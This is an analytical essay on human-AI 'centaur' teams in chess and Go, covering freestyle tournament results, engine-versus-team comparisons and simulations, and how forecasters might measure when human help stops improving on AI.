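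A tournament in 2005 did include engines playing alone. It was the first of eight "freestyle" events, in which entrants could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the results of the main stage, which 43 entrants started:

| Entry | Who or what was playing | Score out of 8 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three ordinary computers | 6.5 | 1 |
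| Ares01 | Hydra, a chess supercomputer, on 32 processors, with human intervention | 4 | 16 |
| Zor_champ | Hydra on 16 processors, with no human | 3.5 | 24 |

ZackS won the final 2.5–1.5 against grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and his own computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 rating points stronger than the two winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen.

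Eight games is a small sample, and the Hydra team had installed the 32-processor version only two days earlier. But Hydra had the better hardware, so a hardware advantage can't explain the result. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using their machines could beat both a strong computer and strong players with a worse method.

### Did ZackS choose its moves?

Accounts differ on what people contributed in these events. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says people usually decided which engine to trust when the engines disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment of their own. Kasparov writes that ZackS "coached" its computers to look deeply into positions, which sounds like a more active role.

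The players' account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), supports Kasparov. Cramton and Stephen picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They divided the candidates between them, analysed each one and compared the engines' evaluations. So they often adopted engine suggestions but didn't simply follow them.

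The game that gave them the lead in the final shows both. They chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and picked a move order they expected to draw Dobrov into their prepared line. On move 23, nearly all their engines preferred a small pawn move. They moved the queen instead, to force Dobrov to misplace his, and played the pawn move one turn later. A few moves after that, one of their engines still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but they won.

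The players did override the engines here, but nobody has shown that their move was better than the engines' move, and Stephen thought Dobrov's position might already have been lost by then. Much of their advantage probably came from preparation. Stephen said he had played over 10,000 engine games online, so he knew how the programs behaved in many kinds of position. ChessBase reported that Cramton later reached the final of the eighth event under another name, which makes it less likely that the 2005 win was luck.

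### Teams against engines, 2006 to 2014

Engines soon did better. An entry running Hydra won the second event, though it's unclear how much its operator contributed (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the sixth event, in 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control played on its own and finished first of 112 entrants in the stage before the final (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But it came sixth in the final, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

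*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the quality of play in 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. But they had slightly fewer than half of the top places when performances were ranked by average error size. The engines that outranked them came mostly from matches with longer time limits than the freestyle events, so more thinking time may have improved an engine's play about as much as a human partner did.

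The best head-to-head evidence comes from a 2014 tournament whose 30 entrants could play each round as a human-engine team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses (Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). Teams had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, which averages 54% when both colours count equally. That is only about one and a half standard errors above an even score, so the lead could be due to chance.

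Hardware may also explain part of the lead. Teams often ran two or more PCs. One private engine, which its owners ran on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores, played 30 of the 96 games and finished even with the teams, with four wins each. The teams scored 58% against all the other engines. The samples are too small to be sure, but this is what we would expect if better hardware could make up for not having a human on the team.

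In one game from the tournament, a player missed a chance to help his engines. He had a winning queen check, but the engines rated it as a draw, and he trusted them and played something else. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check on an ordinary PC, and another engine took 80. When someone first played the check and the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish found the win in about a minute. So a person who only suspected that the check was good could have made the engine's search much faster by trying it. Running several engines would also have helped, since three others found the move in 5 to 11 minutes.

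### Why draws hide the answer

Today's engines are far stronger than those of 2014, and no published match seems to have pitted a team against a current engine with equal hardware and time. People often cite correspondence chess instead, where players may use engines freely and think for days. In the world championship final that ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins only because one player had died (Tani, 2025, in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title.

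Every player in the final had engines, so the tournament compared teams with other teams, and these draws don't show that people add nothing. But they suggest that good engines now make very few losing mistakes for anyone to correct or exploit. If perfect play leads to a draw, a team can choose better moves than an engine throughout a game and still only draw.

Draws also make a small advantage very hard to detect. Suppose a team wins three games against an engine for every one it loses. If 60% of games are drawn, as in 2014, the team scores 60%, and its lead over an even score reaches twice its standard error after 36 games. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gives a draw rate of 98% for many correspondence tournaments. At that rate, the same team scores 50.5% and needs about 800 games to reach the same threshold. The 136 games of the 2025 final took nearly three years.

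Organisers have tried two ways to deal with frequent draws. One is a scoring system, which Nickel was testing in a tournament of 78 games, that gives more points for a draw with extra material than for a draw with equal material. The other is to start games from risky, unbalanced positions. The main engine championship does this to get more decisive games, according to The Spectator Australia. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), a correspondence player welcomes an event with similar openings because he expects few draws there.

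Unbalanced openings would also make a good test of human help. A team and an engine could play each opening twice, swapping colours, on identical computers and with the same time limit. The time limit matters because a person thinking or typing in moves uses up time that an engine could spend calculating. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 recent lines of chess research and found that human-AI collaboration was among the less explored topics.

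### Simulated teams with stronger engines

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) replaces the human with a program to study what happens as the engine gets stronger. The program, Maia, was trained only on human games and imitates a strong club player. Its partner, Leela, learned by playing against itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. The team's score is the share of points it won in 1,000 games against Stockfish.

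With a version of Leela about as strong as Maia, the results were:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A manager trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| An approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The trained manager beat the engine even though it never saw the two suggested moves. It learned which kinds of position suited which partner. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a very strong manager overrates some moves because it doesn't account for the weaker partners playing the moves that follow.

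They then kept Maia fixed and used stronger versions of Leela and of the opponent. Both managers still beat Leela alone at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still made considerable gains, though it rarely used Maia's moves. In these simulations, the weaker partner still produced useful moves after the managers could no longer identify them. This fits the rising break-even ratio, since a stronger engine makes fewer errors for a manager to correct and more good moves for it to override by mistake.

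The oracle overstates the lost potential because it plays out both moves to the end of the game against an exact model of the opponent, which no real manager could do. With that preview, almost any second source of moves, even a poor one, would sometimes help. Maia is also only a stand-in for a person. It can't test an idea on several engines or prepare an opening for a particular opponent, which is much of what ZackS did.

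A pure AI system can combine several engines, because the manager's job of choosing between them doesn't need a person either. According to Marginal Revolution, that choice became important again as engines grew more diverse, but a program now makes it.

### Go, and weaknesses that a high average hides

Go's centaur period seems to have been much shorter, if it had one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 but lost one game after badly misjudging a position. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in 2018 that champions could perhaps have caught such mistakes for "a year at best". He thought people were so far behind by the time AlphaGo's successor Master played Ke Jie in 2017 that they would have been liabilities as partners.

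Gwern's estimate for Go is an inference from playing strength. *Nothing to Check* (2026), an essay on venture capital, states that nobody ever organised a major Go tournament for human-AI teams. Go therefore can't confirm the mixing argument, because the estimate is already based on the assumption that a large enough AI lead makes human help worthless.

There is also evidence that a large lead can hide specific weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a superhuman Go program. The new program had learned to exploit a blind spot in the stronger one without being good at Go in general, and people could beat it easily. They also mention collections of odd chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for superhuman engines.

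The value of a person who can recognise an AI's blind spot depends on how often it comes up. If it decides one ordinary game in 1,000, she can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the AI's score. If an opponent steers every game towards it, she might save most of them. A benchmark made up of ordinary games would show almost none of this benefit. Developers may also fix the weakness or add a second AI that doesn't share it, so even a real human advantage may not last.

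### When has a field left its centaur period?

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post with ideas mostly from Jan Kulveit and writing mostly by Rose Hadshar, divides a field's history into three stages. Gavenčiak, in his comment on the post, proposed identifying the stage by asking how best to spend a fixed budget, such as $1,000, on a project:

| Stage | Who does best | Examples in the post | Best use of the budget |
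|---|---|---|---|
| Human period | People | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations | All on people |
| Cyborg (centaur) period | Human-AI teams | Programming, trading, visual art | Some on each, even if either price changed tenfold |
| AI period | AI alone, or AI and teams about equally | Chess, Go, shogi | All on AI |

The examples are from 2023. Kulveit and Hadshar expect different fields to move between periods at different times, and think some may skip the centaur period or never reach the AI period. The condition for their AI period is also weaker than the mixing argument's, because the period includes fields where people add almost nothing as well as fields where they do harm.

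By the budget test, a field has left the centaur period when the last dollar is always best spent on more AI. This can happen while people are still improving the AI's answers. Suppose an AI solves 80% of a set of problems, and $50 of an expert's time would raise that to 82%. If $50 of extra computing would raise it to 84%, the expert would help, but the money would be better spent on computing.

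Another commenter questioned the post's placing of chess in the AI period and asked for clear evidence that human help had become negligible. Someone guessed in reply that more hardware could now make up for whatever the person contributes. That is plausible, and the 2014 results slightly support it. But where nearly every game is drawn, extra computing may not change the result either. The last dollar then buys almost nothing however the team spends it, so the budget test can't settle the question.

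One commenter suggested that chess will have left the centaur period when correspondence players get bored and stop playing. There are some signs of that. Tani reports that the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next world final, and started it with 15. But entries to the federation's norm tournaments rose by 6% in 2024. In any case, players' enjoyment of the game is poor evidence of whether they improve the engine's moves.

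### How long have forecasters given it?

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reposted Gwern's comment under a title giving any useful human-machine combination no chance of lasting more than ten years. The limit of ten years appears only in the title. In the comment itself, Gwern says that chess's centaur era lasted "barely a decade" and would have been shorter if more people had been seriously researching computer chess. *Nothing to Check* puts it at roughly twenty years.

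The two figures differ mainly because people disagree about when the period began and ended. The first good evidence of a team beating engines is from 2005, and the latest evidence, which is weak, is from 2014. Kasparov thought contests between people and computers had stopped being interesting by about 2004 because the computers had become too strong. If we count from then, human help remained useful for about ten years after computers took the lead, and possibly longer.

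Human help may not last as long in software. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted in *Nothing to Check*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said software was already in its centaur phase and warned that the phase "may be very brief". He gave no number or method, and his company sells AI for programming.

The usual objection to forecasts based on chess and Go is that both games have fixed rules and no hidden information. A user called norswap raised this objection in a comment on avturchin's post. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when it seemed to promise people a lasting role. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection.

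Human help should last longer in fields where information is scattered and feedback is slow than it does in chess. A chess engine sees the whole board, so its human partner can't have private information about the position, while a doctor who has talked to the patient often knows something that the AI doesn't. The engine also gets fast feedback, because it can play itself millions of times and find out who won. But if the hospital records the doctor's conversation and gives the AI the transcript, much of the doctor's advantage may disappear without any improvement in the model.

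Long use of human-AI teams isn't evidence of a long centaur period. *Cyborg Periods* says global supply chains have been in one for decades, and *Nothing to Check* notes that drivers have supervised Tesla's Autopilot since 2015. Neither paper compares the team with an AI working alone. People may stay involved because the law requires it or because someone has to take responsibility.

*Nothing to Check* predicts that human help will last a long time where people can explain and check what the machine does, as in chess, and a short time where good judgment is mostly intuition, as in Go. But two games can't establish this, and there may be a simpler explanation, that Go programs went from beatable to far ahead much faster than chess engines did.

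The formula from Steyvers and colleagues' photograph study gives a rough idea of how much the speed of AI improvement matters. If the correlation between a person's judgments and the AI's is 0.33, a person who gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right can improve on the AI until it reaches about 94%. Starting from a tie at 70%, the AI's error rate has to halve about 2.4 times to get there. The person's help therefore lasts about 2.4 years after the tie if the error rate halves every year, or about ten months if it halves every four months.

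Error overlap matters just as much. If the correlation is 0.5, she stops helping once the AI reaches about 85% accuracy, after one halving of its error rate. At the lower correlation, an expert who is right 90% of the time could in theory keep helping through about eleven halvings, although her contribution would become too small to notice long before then. These figures assume an ideal way of combining the two judgments, so real teams would probably lose their advantage sooner.

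### What should a forecaster measure?

To predict when human help will stop being useful in a field, forecasters need to test people and successive AI models on the same kinds of task. People should answer before they see the AI's output, so that forecasters can measure how often both err on the same tasks. Forecasters also need to record each time a person overrides the AI, and whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. The AI working alone should get extra computing that costs as much as the person's time, for instance to make more attempts or consult a second model.

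In an invented example, a person and an AI answer the same 1,000 questions. The person gets 60% right, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She corrects half of the AI's errors on questions she gets right, and she overrides the AI on 5% of the questions that only it gets right. Spending the money for her help on more computing instead would fix a fifth of the AI's errors.

| Model | AI alone | Errors only the person could correct | Team | AI with extra computing |
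|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 120 | 844 | 840 |
| Second | 900 | 60 | 912 | 920 |
| Third | 980 | 12 | 966 | 984 |

With the first model, the team beats the AI even when the AI gets the extra computing. With the second, the team beats the AI only when the AI doesn't get it, so a study without the extra computing would date the end of the centaur period one model too late. With the third, the person lowers the score, although she still knows 12 answers that the AI doesn't and overrides it as selectively as before.

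In practice, her override quality would change too. Stephen's thousands of engine games were useful because he could keep using the same engines. When developers replace a model every few months, users have less time to learn where it fails, and some of what they have learned stops being true. Forecasters should test people who have practised with each model as well as people who are new to it. If the practised group still beats the AI and the new group doesn't, the length of the centaur period may depend partly on how often the models change.
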